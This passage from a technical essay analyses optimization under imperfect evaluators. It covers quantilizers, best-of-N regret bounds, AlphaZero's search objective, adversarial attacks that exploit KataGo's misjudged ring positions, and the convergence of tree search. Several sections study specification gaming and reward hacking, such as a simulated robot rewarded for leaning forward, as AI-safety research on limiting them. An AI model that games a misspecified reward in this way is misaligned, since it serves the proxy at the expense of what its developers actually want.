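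It is less clear that the KL divergence measures how much computation an ordinary search uses. In his thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) considered a program that inspects some of the numbers in a shuffled list of ten and returns the largest it has seen. The KL divergence was almost exactly proportional to the number of comparisons, with a correlation of 0.9991. But this depends on the list being short: in a very large set, going from 10 draws to 100 raises the KL divergence only from 1.4 to 3.6. A penalty on KL divergence therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of the computation, and a program penalized for each draw instead would stop much earlier.

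*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) states that, to an outside observer, planning that runs out of resources will look like explicit optimization of the penalized objective. The observer can't conclude much from this, because any P that gives some probability to every option in D is the exact optimum for the utility (1/β) ln[P(a)/D(a)]. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge the general point that "optimal" only has meaning relative to an objective, and that someone can construct a suitable objective for any policy.

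### Quantilizers

When V is unreliable, there is a case for deliberately limiting a search. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a q-quantilizer, which ranks the options by V and then picks at random from the top fraction q of D, in proportion to their probabilities under D. If D describes what a person would do, the quantilizer behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximizer, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work.

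A 0.01-quantilizer can pick an option at most 100 times as often as D does. In general, if Q(a) is the probability that a q-quantilizer picks option a,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, the amount by which V overstates X, and assume that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a),

which is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of a single draw from D. For example, take an action with a hidden cost of 1,000 that D produces once in a million draws, and let all other actions have no hidden cost. A maximizer will choose this action every time if V ranks it first. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000 times, for an expected cost of at most 0.1.

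No rule gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer from the same information. A rule that picks some action a more than D(a)/q of the time will break the cost limit if all the hidden cost is on that action. Among the rules that stay within the limit for every action, a quantilizer has the highest average V because it picks the highest-ranked actions as often as the limit allows.

Ordinary best-of-N has a similar limit. It must draw an option a before it can return it, so it returns a with probability at most N × D(a), and its expected hidden harm is at most N times that of a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a 0.01-quantilizer. If estimates follow a standard normal distribution, the quantilizer's choices have an average estimate of 2.67, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. A small sampling search is already limited about as much as a quantilizer, but its limit loosens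 as it draws more options.

A quantilizer's choice is in the top fraction under V by construction, but the guarantee about X requires the hidden cost to be low on average under D. *When to use quantilization* argues that this can be expected when D comes from human demonstrations, because a teacher may leave some possible failures out of the reward function, but probably not the mistakes they often make themselves.

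The sign of the hidden part also matters. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that quantilizers keep a weaker guarantee if X can exceed V by a limited amount, but have none if X can exceed V without limit. If half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000, the average is zero, so the demonstrations look safe. But if V ranks the costly half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 1,000 every time. Only pure imitation, drawing from D, has a guarantee in this case.

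Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the reward given to the program differed from the true one. In Hopper, a one-legged robot received reward for leaning forward, when the real aim was to travel without falling over. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations had better true scores than programs trained to maximize the given reward. The 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey notes that the programs learned from samples of D and only approximated the quantilizer's distribution. Video Pinball had 380 recorded games, so the top 1% contained about four.

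The guarantee also weakens when a program makes many decisions. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices in a row, it can produce a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as often as D does. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the known weaknesses. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, under an assumption about the independence of costs.

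### Coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much performance a sampling search must lose when its evaluator is imperfect. In their sample-and-evaluate framework, the program can only draw options from D and see the estimate V and the probability D(a) for each one.

They measure the evaluator's error by its root mean square under D:

ε = √(average of (V − X)² over draws from D).

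ε is easier to find than the largest error over all options, which earlier sections needed for lookahead, because a developer can estimate ε from a random sample from D if they can determine X for each option in the sample. But like the mean squared error in the last section, ε can be small even if V badly overrates a few rare options.

Regret here is relative to a comparison policy π, which could be any distribution over the options. Its coverage coefficient is

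C = average of π(a)/D(a) over the options that π chooses.

A higher C means that D covers the policy's choices less well. A 0.01-quantilizer with a perfect evaluator draws only from the best 1% of D, so it picks each of those options 100 times as often as D does, and C = 100. Another of Mroueh's bounds shows that best-of-N with a perfect evaluator has a C of at most N²/(2N − 1), so best-of-200 also has a C of about 100.

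C and ε together link V to X. For any policy with coverage coefficient C, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the evaluator's average absolute error over the policy's choices is at most √C × ε. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the average error can be as large as 0.5, ten times the typical error over D.

Huang and colleagues proved that some loss of this order is unavoidable. For any program in the framework and any C of at least 16 that D allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least

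¼ × √C × ε,

or 0.125 in this example. The program cannot avoid the loss by drawing more options.

For example, suppose the options fall into 100 groups, each with probability 1% under D. The options in one group have a true value of 1, and all others have a true value of 0.5. The evaluator gives every option 0.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 on 1% of draws, and ε = 0.05. The comparison policy picks from the good group and gets 1. The program cannot tell which group is good, and whatever rule it uses, it picks from at least one group no more than 1% of the time. If that group is the good one, the program's average value is at most 0.505 and its regret is at least 0.495.

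### Why best-of-N can fail with a large budget

For true values between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N by a constant multiple of

C ln(1/ε)/N + √N × ε,

provided N is large enough compared with C. The first term falls as N grows, because the program becomes more likely to draw something as good as the comparison policy's choices. The second term comes from the evaluator. Since best-of-N returns any option at most N times as often as D produces it, the mean squared error of its winners can be up to Nε², and their average error up to √N × ε.

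With the best choice of N, the bound is roughly (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound is smaller, of order √C × ε. If C = 100 and ε = 0.001, these are about 0.046 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues showed that the difference is real, because in some cases best-of-N has a regret of order ε^(2/3) for every N.

The second term can also reflect a real loss from a large budget. Suppose 99% of the options have a true value of 0.4, which the evaluator estimates correctly, and the other 1% are worthless but are estimated at 0.5. Then ε is again 0.05, and best-of-N returns a worthless option whenever it draws one.

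| Options drawn, N | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.396 |
| 10 | 0.362 |
| 100 | 0.146 |
| 459 | 0.004 |

The rank formula implies that with 459 draws, the program has a 99% chance of returning something in the top 1% under V, and everything in that top 1% is worthless. This is an extreme form of the optimizer's curse. A developer could avoid it here by keeping N small, but Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible in practice to know where performance starts to fall, particularly for an individual prompt.

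Best-of-N does nearly as well as any method can if no option is much more likely under the comparison policy than under D. C is the average value of π(a)/D(a), and C∞ is the largest. If N is about C∞ ln(1/ε), the regret is of order √C∞ × ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. But C∞ can be far larger than C when the policy strongly favours a few options that D rarely produces.

### A search that does not get worse

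The budget in best-of-N does two jobs. Raising it finds better options and also removes the limit on how far the search moves from D. Huang and colleagues' alternative, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate parameter β for that limit. It aims to pick each option with probability

D(a) × max(0, V(a) − λ)/β,

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (A higher β means more restraint here, whereas in Ortega and Braun's formula it means less.) The program draws N options and uses their scores to calculate λ. It then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, V(a) − λ), and returns the first it accepts.

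This distribution maximizes the average V minus a penalty proportional to C′ − 1, where C′ is the coverage coefficient of the program's own choices. The average error over those choices is at most √C′ × ε, so the penalty makes the program rely less on estimates that could be most wrong. With β = ε/√C, where C is the comparison policy's coefficient, the regret is of order √C × ε, which matches the lower bound except for a constant factor. Achieving this regret takes roughly √C/ε draws.

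In the example with worthless options, setting β = 0.05 gives a cutoff λ of 0.351. The program then returns a worthless option 3% of the time, and the options it returns have an average true value of 0.388. That is slightly worse than a random draw, but a larger N doesn't lower it further. In general, performance can fall as N rises if it starts above the guaranteed level, but once N is large enough it never falls below that level.

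A KL penalty does not provide the same protection. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the exponential formula can miss the √C × ε guarantee no matter how strong the penalty is. Sampling from the formula can also take far more draws than the pessimistic method. If almost every option has an estimate near 0 and a few have an estimate of 1, the exponential formula with a penalty weight of 0.05 can take around e^20 draws, or nearly 500 million. With the same weight, the pessimistic method needs a number of draws proportional to 1/0.05 = 20, apart from a logarithmic factor.

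The choice of β still depends on ε and C, which the developer may not know. But the developer can tune β once and then use the largest budget available.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, using small language models and four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1%, and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%.

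The pessimistic method did better on average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured this method, because the researchers used the best β for each case but a fixed budget for best-of-N. They suggest that the tasks explain the small differences. When every answer is either right or wrong, a policy that picks among the right answers in proportion to D has C∞ equal to C, and best-of-N is close to optimal. A score for the quality of the whole proof might show a clearer difference between the methods, but they did not test this.

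### What if the proposal distribution is bad?

Any choice can score well if D gives enough probability to worse options. For example, if D gives all 30 legal moves in a chess position the same probability, the third-best move is in the top 10% and scores 3.3 bits. If D instead describes a strong player who plays the best move 60% of the time, the second-best 25% and the third-best 10%, a draw from D is at least as good 95% of the time, and the same move scores 0.07 bits. Adding useless options inflates scores further. With 970 of them added and all 1,000 options equally likely, every legal move is in the top 3%, including the ones that lose at once.

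A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar objection in the comments. Outputting ten million identical bits scores 9,999,999 bits because only two outputs are correct, all zeros and all ones, yet a few lines of code can do it. Producing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song is much harder, but it scores lower because more outputs would count as a success. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for someone who could only guess random strings and learn whether each was right. It seems easy because people immediately think of the short program. Their proposal distribution favours short programs over random strings, and under that distribution the task scores very few bits.

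The objection is therefore correct about rank and bits. A claim that a choice is in the top 1% has no clear meaning until someone specifies D, and whoever makes the claim should do so before seeing the choice. The natural candidate for D is the distribution the search itself uses, such as the move probabilities from AlphaZero's network. This prevents padding, but it makes the standard too easy for a search with poor proposals, because a program that considers only bad moves can pick the best of them every time. In the terms of the first section, rank under the search's own D can detect the evaluation part of regret but not the generation part.

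A quantilizer has the opposite problem, because a bad D weakens its guarantee. If the demonstrations are often harmful, a limit of 100 times their average harm provides no protection. And if D generates random keystrokes, even the top 1% of its samples are not useful programs.

Coverage deals with the objection better because the comparison policy stays fixed when D changes. If the policy always plays the best move and D gives each of the 30 legal moves the same probability, C = 30. With ε = 0.02, √C × ε is 0.11. Adding the 970 useless options raises C to 1,000. If the evaluator scores all of them exactly, ε falls to 0.0035, because 97% of draws now have no error, and √C × ε is still 0.11. Any errors on them would raise that figure. Padding can therefore make the choice's rank look arbitrarily high without improving this guarantee.

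## What does AlphaZero's search maximize after a finite number of simulations?

AlphaZero's search also balances an estimate against a proposal distribution, although its designers wrote the rule by hand rather than deriving it from an objective. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that the rule nevertheless steers the search towards the exact maximum of a specific quantity. This quantity combines the search's own estimates with the network's move probabilities, and it changes as the number of simulations grows.

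### One simulation

For any position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each legal move, called the prior, and an estimate of the result. A simulation has the same steps as in UCT, the version of Monte Carlo tree search described earlier, but a different rule for choosing moves on the way down. At each position already in the tree, AlphaZero follows the move a with the highest score

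q(a) + c × p(a) × √N/(1 + n(a)).

Here q(a) is the average estimate for move a so far, p(a) is its prior, n(a) is its visit count, N is the total visit count for all moves from that position, and c is again a constant. The bonus for seldom-tried moves is proportional to the prior, unlike UCT's.

When the search adds a new position, it gets the prior and the estimated result from the network, or the actual result from the rules if the game is over. It then updates the visit counts and averages along the path, changing the sign of the result at each level because a good result for one player is bad for the other. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits or, in training games, picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits.

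Suppose a position has two moves with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their average estimates stay at 0.5 and 0.6, and let c = 1. After 99 simulations, with 54 visits to the first move and 45 to the second, the scores are

0.5 + 0.8 × 9.95/55 = 0.645 and 0.6 + 0.2 × 9.95/46 = 0.643.

The next simulation therefore goes to the first move, even though its estimate is lower.

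### The objective behind the visit counts

Let y(a) be the share of visits that goes to move a. Grill and colleagues showed that these shares approximate the policy y that maximizes

Σ y(a)q(a) − λ KL(p‖y), where λ = c√N/(|A| + N)

and |A| is the number of legal moves. The first term is the average estimate. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, and its weight λ falls roughly as 1/√N. (In some versions c rises slowly with N, so λ falls a little more slowly.)

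Ortega and Braun's formula in the last section also had a KL penalty, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. Here the penalty is

KL(p‖y) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/y(a)],

which grows without limit as the share of any move with a positive prior approaches zero. The best policy therefore never abandons such a move completely.

To find this policy, consider a small increase in y(a). It changes the objective at a rate of

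q(a) + λp(a)/y(a).

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every move, since otherwise the search could gain by shifting some of its visits from a move with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Calling the common rate α and solving for y(a) gives

y(a) = λp(a)/(α − q(a)).

Only one value of α above the highest estimate makes the shares add up to 1. In the example, 100 simulations give λ = 0.098 and α = 0.643, so the first move gets 0.8 × 0.098/0.143, or about 55%, and the second gets the other 45%.

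| Simulations, N | Weight on the prior, λ | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.264 | 72% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.098 | 55% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 23% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 8% | 92% |

The two moves are level at about 140 simulations. With a smaller budget, AlphaZero plays the first move, so it does not maximize V even over the moves it has examined. For two moves, the crossover comes at roughly

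N = (2c × difference in priors / difference in estimates)²,

which is 144 here. If the estimates differed by only 0.01, the search would need about 14,400 simulations to overrule the prior.

The order of the distributions in the penalty matters a lot for large budgets. With the same λ at 10,000 simulations, Ortega and Braun's exponential formula would give the first move 0.02%, or about two visits, while AlphaZero gives it about 780. Once the second move is well ahead, the first move's share falls as 8/√N, so its number of visits keeps growing.

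Grill and colleagues proved a similar result for UCT. Its visit shares approximate those that maximize an objective with a different penalty, and the share of an inferior move falls roughly as (ln N)/N, where N is the number of simulations.

### How closely the visits follow the objective

The proof that the visits approximate this policy is short. Give every move one extra visit, to avoid dividing by zero, and write its current share as

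ŷ(a) = (1 + n(a))/(|A| + N).

The selection score is then exactly q(a) + λp(a)/ŷ(a), the rate of change derived above. Each simulation goes to the move where a small increase in share would raise the objective most.

Substituting the formula for the target share y(a) turns the score into

α + λp(a) × [1/ŷ(a) − 1/y(a)].

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so at least one move is at or below its target, and its score is at least α. The move with the highest score must then also be at or below its target. If the targets stay fixed, one more visit can carry that move past its target by at most 1/(|A| + N). No move ever exceeds its target by more than this, so no move can fall short by more than the combined excess of the others. After N simulations, the gap between any move's share and its target is therefore at most

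(|A| − 1)/(|A| + N).

With two moves and 100 simulations, the bound is about one percentage point. With 30 moves, it is 22 points at 100 simulations, which is too loose to help much in identifying the leading move, but it falls to 0.3 points at 10,000 simulations.

The bound requires every prior to be positive, every simulation to go to a move at or below its target, and the target to stay constant. AlphaZero's rule meets the second condition with respect to the current target, but not the third, because λ falls with each simulation and the estimates change as the tree grows. In the example, the target moves slowly enough to cause no problem, and following the rule by hand gives visit counts of 55 and 45 after 100 simulations.

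Real estimates can change by much more. Suppose that after 10,000 simulations the first move has about 780 visits and the second has 9,220, and the estimate for the first move then rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The target policy's probability for the first move jumps to about 98%. But the search never removes visits, so it needs at least another 8,400 simulations before the first move has the most. Until then, AlphaZero plays the second move, even though its own estimates rate that move lower and the policy that the visits supposedly approximate gives it a probability of only about 2%.

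### An objective made of estimates

The true value X enters this objective only when a simulation reaches the end of the game. Otherwise, q is an average of the network's outputs. Grill and colleagues' result is an exact statement about V and the prior, and it would also hold for a network that had learned nothing about chess.

In the two-move example, suppose the true winning chances are 0.55 for the first move and 0.45 for the second, so that the prior favours the better move and the estimates favour the worse one. A program that drew its move directly from the prior would win 53.0% of the time. If it drew in proportion to the optimal shares, it would win 50.5% of the time after 100 simulations and 45.8% after 10,000. A program that played the most visited move would drop from 55% to 45% as its budget passed 140 simulations. If the true chances were swapped, the objective would be the same,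 but each of these changes would be an improvement.

Even a perfect network doesn't make q equal to X, because q averages over good and bad replies. This averaging also caused errors in Nguyen and Ramanujan's games. AlphaZero's search chooses the opponent's replies by the same rule as its own moves. Suppose the opponent has one reply that gives it a 0.5 chance of winning, with a prior of 0.8, and another that gives it a 0.6 chance, with a prior of 0.2. The program's winning chance against the better reply is 0.4, but after 100 simulations of this position the average is 0.455, because more than half of them followed the weaker reply. After 10,000 simulations, the average is 0.408. The error shrinks as the prior has less influence on which replies the search chooses.

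The scale of the estimates also affects how soon the second move overtakes the first. MuZero rescales its estimates so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the estimates in the tree ran from 0.4 to 0.7, the 0.1 difference between the two moves would become 0.33, and the second move would overtake the first after about 9 simulations instead of 140. A single extreme estimate elsewhere in the tree could widen the range and delay the point at which this happens.

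### Replacing the visit counts

The optimal policy has a formula, so a program can compute it directly from q and the prior instead of waiting for the visit distribution to approach it. Grill and colleagues did this in a scaled-down version of MuZero, using the exact policy to act, to choose where to search, and as the training target for the network's prior.

The change helped most with small budgets. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 possible actions, the new version was much better than MuZero at 5 simulations per move, and the two reached comparable scores from about 24 simulations. With 5 simulations, visit shares can only be multiples of 20%, so they are a crude training target. Most of the improvement there came from training on the exact policy instead. At 50 simulations, the smaller remaining gain came mostly from using the exact policy inside the search, where many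 positions still have few visits. On four simulated robot tasks, the new version scored 644 to MuZero's 533 on one and within 2% of MuZero on the others.

These gains are in game score, so unlike the theorem, they are evidence about X. They suggest that MuZero's rough approximation to the objective lowered its score when simulations were scarce, but they don't show that this objective is the best one to approximate.

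*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) goes further and uses the exact policy at every position in the tree. Its search, RMCTS, divides its simulations among the moves in proportion to the prior, and does the same at each position below. After evaluating these positions, it works back from the leaves. At each position, it computes the optimal policy from the estimates below and uses the average estimate under that policy as the position's value.

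A one-player game illustrates this. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left scores −3 and right scores 2. The prior gives left and right equal probability at both choices, and the search has 1,003 simulations. At the second choice, the optimal policy goes right 99.6% of the time, which makes the position worth just under 2. At the first choice, the search then goes right with probability 98.4%. If it had weighted the outcomes of the second choice by the prior, it would have valued that position at −0.5 and gone left.

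RMCTS selects positions to search before it has any estimates, so it can send them to the network in large batches. It is often more than 40 times as fast as AlphaZero's search for a single starting position, and about 3 times as fast for a large batch of positions. On Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, networks trained with RMCTS matched those trained with AlphaZero's search in about a third of the time.

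The drawback is that RMCTS can't shift simulations away from a move that turns out to be bad. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and 10,000 simulations, it spends about 8,000 on the first move no matter how bad that move turns out to be, while AlphaZero would spend about 780. Both searches apply the same objective to the current position, but with different estimates. If a decisive line lies deep under the second move, AlphaZero has more than four times as many simulations to find it.

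### Go as a test

An attack on a Go program showed how far apart V and X can be in practice. In Go, a board game, players place stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, was released by the programmer David Wu in 2019 and was the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They let this adversary query KataGo's network, and trained it with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

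| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into one kind of position that KataGo's network evaluates incorrectly, in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a closed ring that the adversary can capture. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

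KataGo uses a version of AlphaZero's rule to choose where to search. With c = 1, ten million simulations would reduce λ to about 0.0003, so a move rated 0.01 below the best would get at most about 3% of the visits. The prior at the current position therefore can't explain much of the loss. KataGo came very close to maximizing q, but q was wrong. The prior may still have contributed deeper in the tree, where positions have far fewer visits and so a larger λ.

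More search helped. The samples of 50 games are too small to separate 82% from 72% with confidence, but both are clearly below 97.3%. Running ten million simulations per move is hardly a practical defence, since it takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

Wu explained the weakness in a comment on FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board*. KataGo's self-play training games contain too few ring-shaped groups for the network to learn to evaluate them, and its knowledge of fights between ordinary groups apparently doesn't carry over to them. KataGo learned to predict the result of games between copies of itself, and for most positions this is a good substitute for the value under best play. The adversary wins by reaching positions that neither copy would have steered towards.

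One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time on a public server.

### Defences and later networks

From December 2022, KataGo's training included some games that started from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), each against adversaries trained to beat it.

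| Defence | Best adversary's win rate at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|
| Training from hand-picked ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A transformer in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% |

Each round of the second defence produced a network that beat the previous adversaries, usually more than 95% of the time with enough search. The final adversary still found a variant that worked, using about a quarter of the computation used for the defended network. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to handle. The networks seem to have learned each variant separately rather than the general concept of a ring.

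Convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring points, which might explain why they miss a pattern that spans the board. The third defence tested this by using a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it lost too. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the more likely cause.

They also found another kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing because its network doesn't account for a rule about repeated positions. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations but did much worse against longer searches. KataGo can misjudge a ring for much longer than it misjudges this attack. According to Wu, the prior and the value estimate are both wrong here, but the mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, so a search finds it fairly easily.

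Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a better result by combining the two network designs. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, they alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. It is hard to know how much of this improvement would last against new adversaries, because Tseng and colleagues' defended networks also resisted the adversaries they had already faced.

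These results are for networks from 2024 and earlier. KataGo has since moved to its own transformer design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but doesn't mention ring positions. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still includes circular groups among the things that are difficult for Go programs.

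A match in July 2026 tested KataGo against ordinary strong play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one, according to the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap and, in the final game, had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The newspaper gave Shin's winning chance at the start of that game as 99%. A two-stone handicap would be nearly decisive between equal players, yet KataGo won one of the three games, so the 99% is a poor guide to the chance of beating this opponent. For the same reason, the match is weak evidence of whether KataGo's moves were the best available.

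A direct test would compare a program's moves with perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites one for Awari, a board game for which researchers have computed the true value of every position. Two leading programs, which people had thought almost perfect, chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. Nobody can calculate the same figure for KataGo, because Go on a full-size board has around 10^172 possible positions, far too many for such a database.

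## How can "nearly the best" be defined relative to the computation available?

Nobody can compare KataGo's moves with perfect play, but the weaker claim that a program of its kind would find the best move with enough simulations may hold. A search is consistent if its choice converges to the best option under X as its budget N grows without limit. Two other standards take limited computation as given. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. Under the value-of-computation standard, a program should keep searching as long as the expected improvement is worth more than the computation it requires.

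### Convergence

*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT and a convergence theorem for problems that end after D steps, with a finite number of actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. If UCT multiplies its exploration term by D, the probability that it picks a wrong first action falls to zero as the number of simulations N grows, at least as fast as some power of 1/N.

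The argument starts at the last decision in the tree, where each action's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. UCT tries the inferior actions only about ln N times in N visits, so the average payoff there approaches that of the best action. One level up, the averages drift while the choices below are still changing, but they eventually settle, and the same argument applies at each level up to the root. Averaging over good and bad continuations, which misled UCT in Nguyen and Ramanujan's games, does no harm in the limit because almost every visit goes to the best continuation.

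The search converges to the best option under X only if it has a source of exact results. The usual version of UCT uses the evaluator only once for each nonterminal position. If the game tree contains M such positions, at most M of the N scores come from the evaluator, and the rest come from the rules. The evaluator's influence therefore vanishes as N grows, however inaccurate the evaluator is. But for chess, M is around 10^120 by Shannon's figures, so nearly every score in a realistic search from the opening position is an estimate.

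If the search cuts off every simulation at a fixed depth instead, the evaluator's influence never vanishes. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, analysed such a search for discounted problems in which each action has a predictable effect. With leaf estimates within ε of the truth and a depth of H, the average error in the root's value is at most

γ^H ε + (a term that shrinks as 1/√N).

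With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and H = 10, the first term is 0.017, and more simulations don't reduce it.

A best-of-N search that scores options only with V has no exact results to correct it. With enough draws it will almost certainly find an option in any given top fraction under V, so it converges to the maximum of V. Suppose the program from the first section draws moves A, B and C with equal probability. It plays A whenever it draws it, and it has a 98% chance of drawing A in ten draws. Its average winning chance falls from 0.550 with one draw to 0.502 with ten, and to 0.500 in the limit. By contrast, a search that returns only proofs accepted by Lean's kernel is consistent, provided its proposal distribution gives some valid proof a positive probability.

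### How long convergence can take

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduces a one-player game that defeats UCT. The player makes up to D choices between stopping and continuing. Stopping at the first choice gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing every time gives 1. With D = 16, stopping at the first choice gives 0.9375 and every later stop gives less, so the search finds nothing better until it continues 16 times in a row.

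The search goes on only when the exploration term outweighs this difference, which is at least 1/D. If n is the number of visits to one position and m the number to the next one along the chain, then

√(2 ln n/m) ≥ 1/D, so n ≥ e^(m/(2D²)).

Visits also at least double with each step back towards the start. For D = 16, the position after two choices must therefore have at least 8,192 visits before the search first reaches the end of the chain. The position after one choice must have e^16, or about 8.9 million, and the start must have about e^17,356. An exhaustive search of a full tree with 16 two-way choices would check only 65,536 lines.

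The original proof contained an oversight. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected it and extended the result to AlphaZero's rule. (Some of their printed examples don't match their formulas, so the figures below come from the formulas.)

| Exploration term | Chain length, D | Simulations needed, at least | Lines in a full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
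| UCT, √(2 ln n/m) | 16 | 10^7,537 | 65,536 |
| Square-root version, √(√n/m) | 32 | 10^308 | 4.3 billion |
| AlphaZero's rule, equal priors, c = 4 | 20 | 10^77 | 1.0 million |

Coquelin and Munos explain that the search is too optimistic about what it has already found, because its exploration terms are not true upper limits on the values of positions. Their version with true limits avoids the worst delays, but it may try both first actions almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one is obviously better.

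Ordinary games are easier for UCT. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random game trees in which the sum of the numbers along the path decides the winner. With B moves per position and a depth of D, UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) simulations to find the right move. Alpha-beta searches about that many positions, which is still far too many for a whole game of chess.

The theorem also needed correction. UCT's logarithmic term suits averages of independent draws, for which large errors are exponentially rare. Higher in the tree, however, each payoff depends on earlier results from the search below it. Shah and colleagues pointed out that the 2006 proof relied on an independence condition that fails here. They replaced the term with one proportional to n^(1/4)/√m, which grows faster with n and so makes the search explore more, and proved convergence for that version. *Finite-Time Analysis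 of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) applies the same correction to problems in which the program observes only part of the state.

The corrected term is the one in the second row of the table, up to constants that the theorem does not specify. A search can therefore have a valid proof of convergence and still be impractically slow on some problems.

A guarantee for a fixed budget would be more useful. Li, Nguyen and Jun (2026) give what they believe is the first in *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search*. It covers two-level trees with K moves and L replies to each, where a move's value is its value after the opponent's best reply. The program takes T noisy samples of the outcomes, then recommends a move. The probability that this move is more than ε worse than the best falls exponentially in T/H, apart from logarithmic factors, where H measures how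 hard the moves are to tell apart and is at most KL/ε². With 30 moves, 30 replies and ε = 0.1, H is at most 90,000, so a few hundred samples guarantee nothing. The samples must also average to the true values. If they come from a biased evaluator, the guarantee applies to V instead.

### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that a chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually and still take 10^50 times too long. On a tournament clock, a program that searches to the end of the game simply loses on time. They proposed to judge whole programs instead of single choices. Let L be the set of programs that machine M can run, and E a range of tasks with a probability for each. If X(l, M, E) is the average true value that program l achieves, a bounded-optimal program is

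l* = argmax X(l, M, E) over all programs l in L.

The cost of computation needs no separate term, since a program that acts too late gets a worse result.

Their main example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. Its program is a list of recognition procedures, which it runs in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the result of the most accurate procedure it has finished. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20%, 50% and 70% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

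| Procedures run | Finished after | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second | 2 s | 16% |
| 5-second | 5 s | 25% |
| 7-second | 7 s | 21% |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 2 s, 7 s | 25% |
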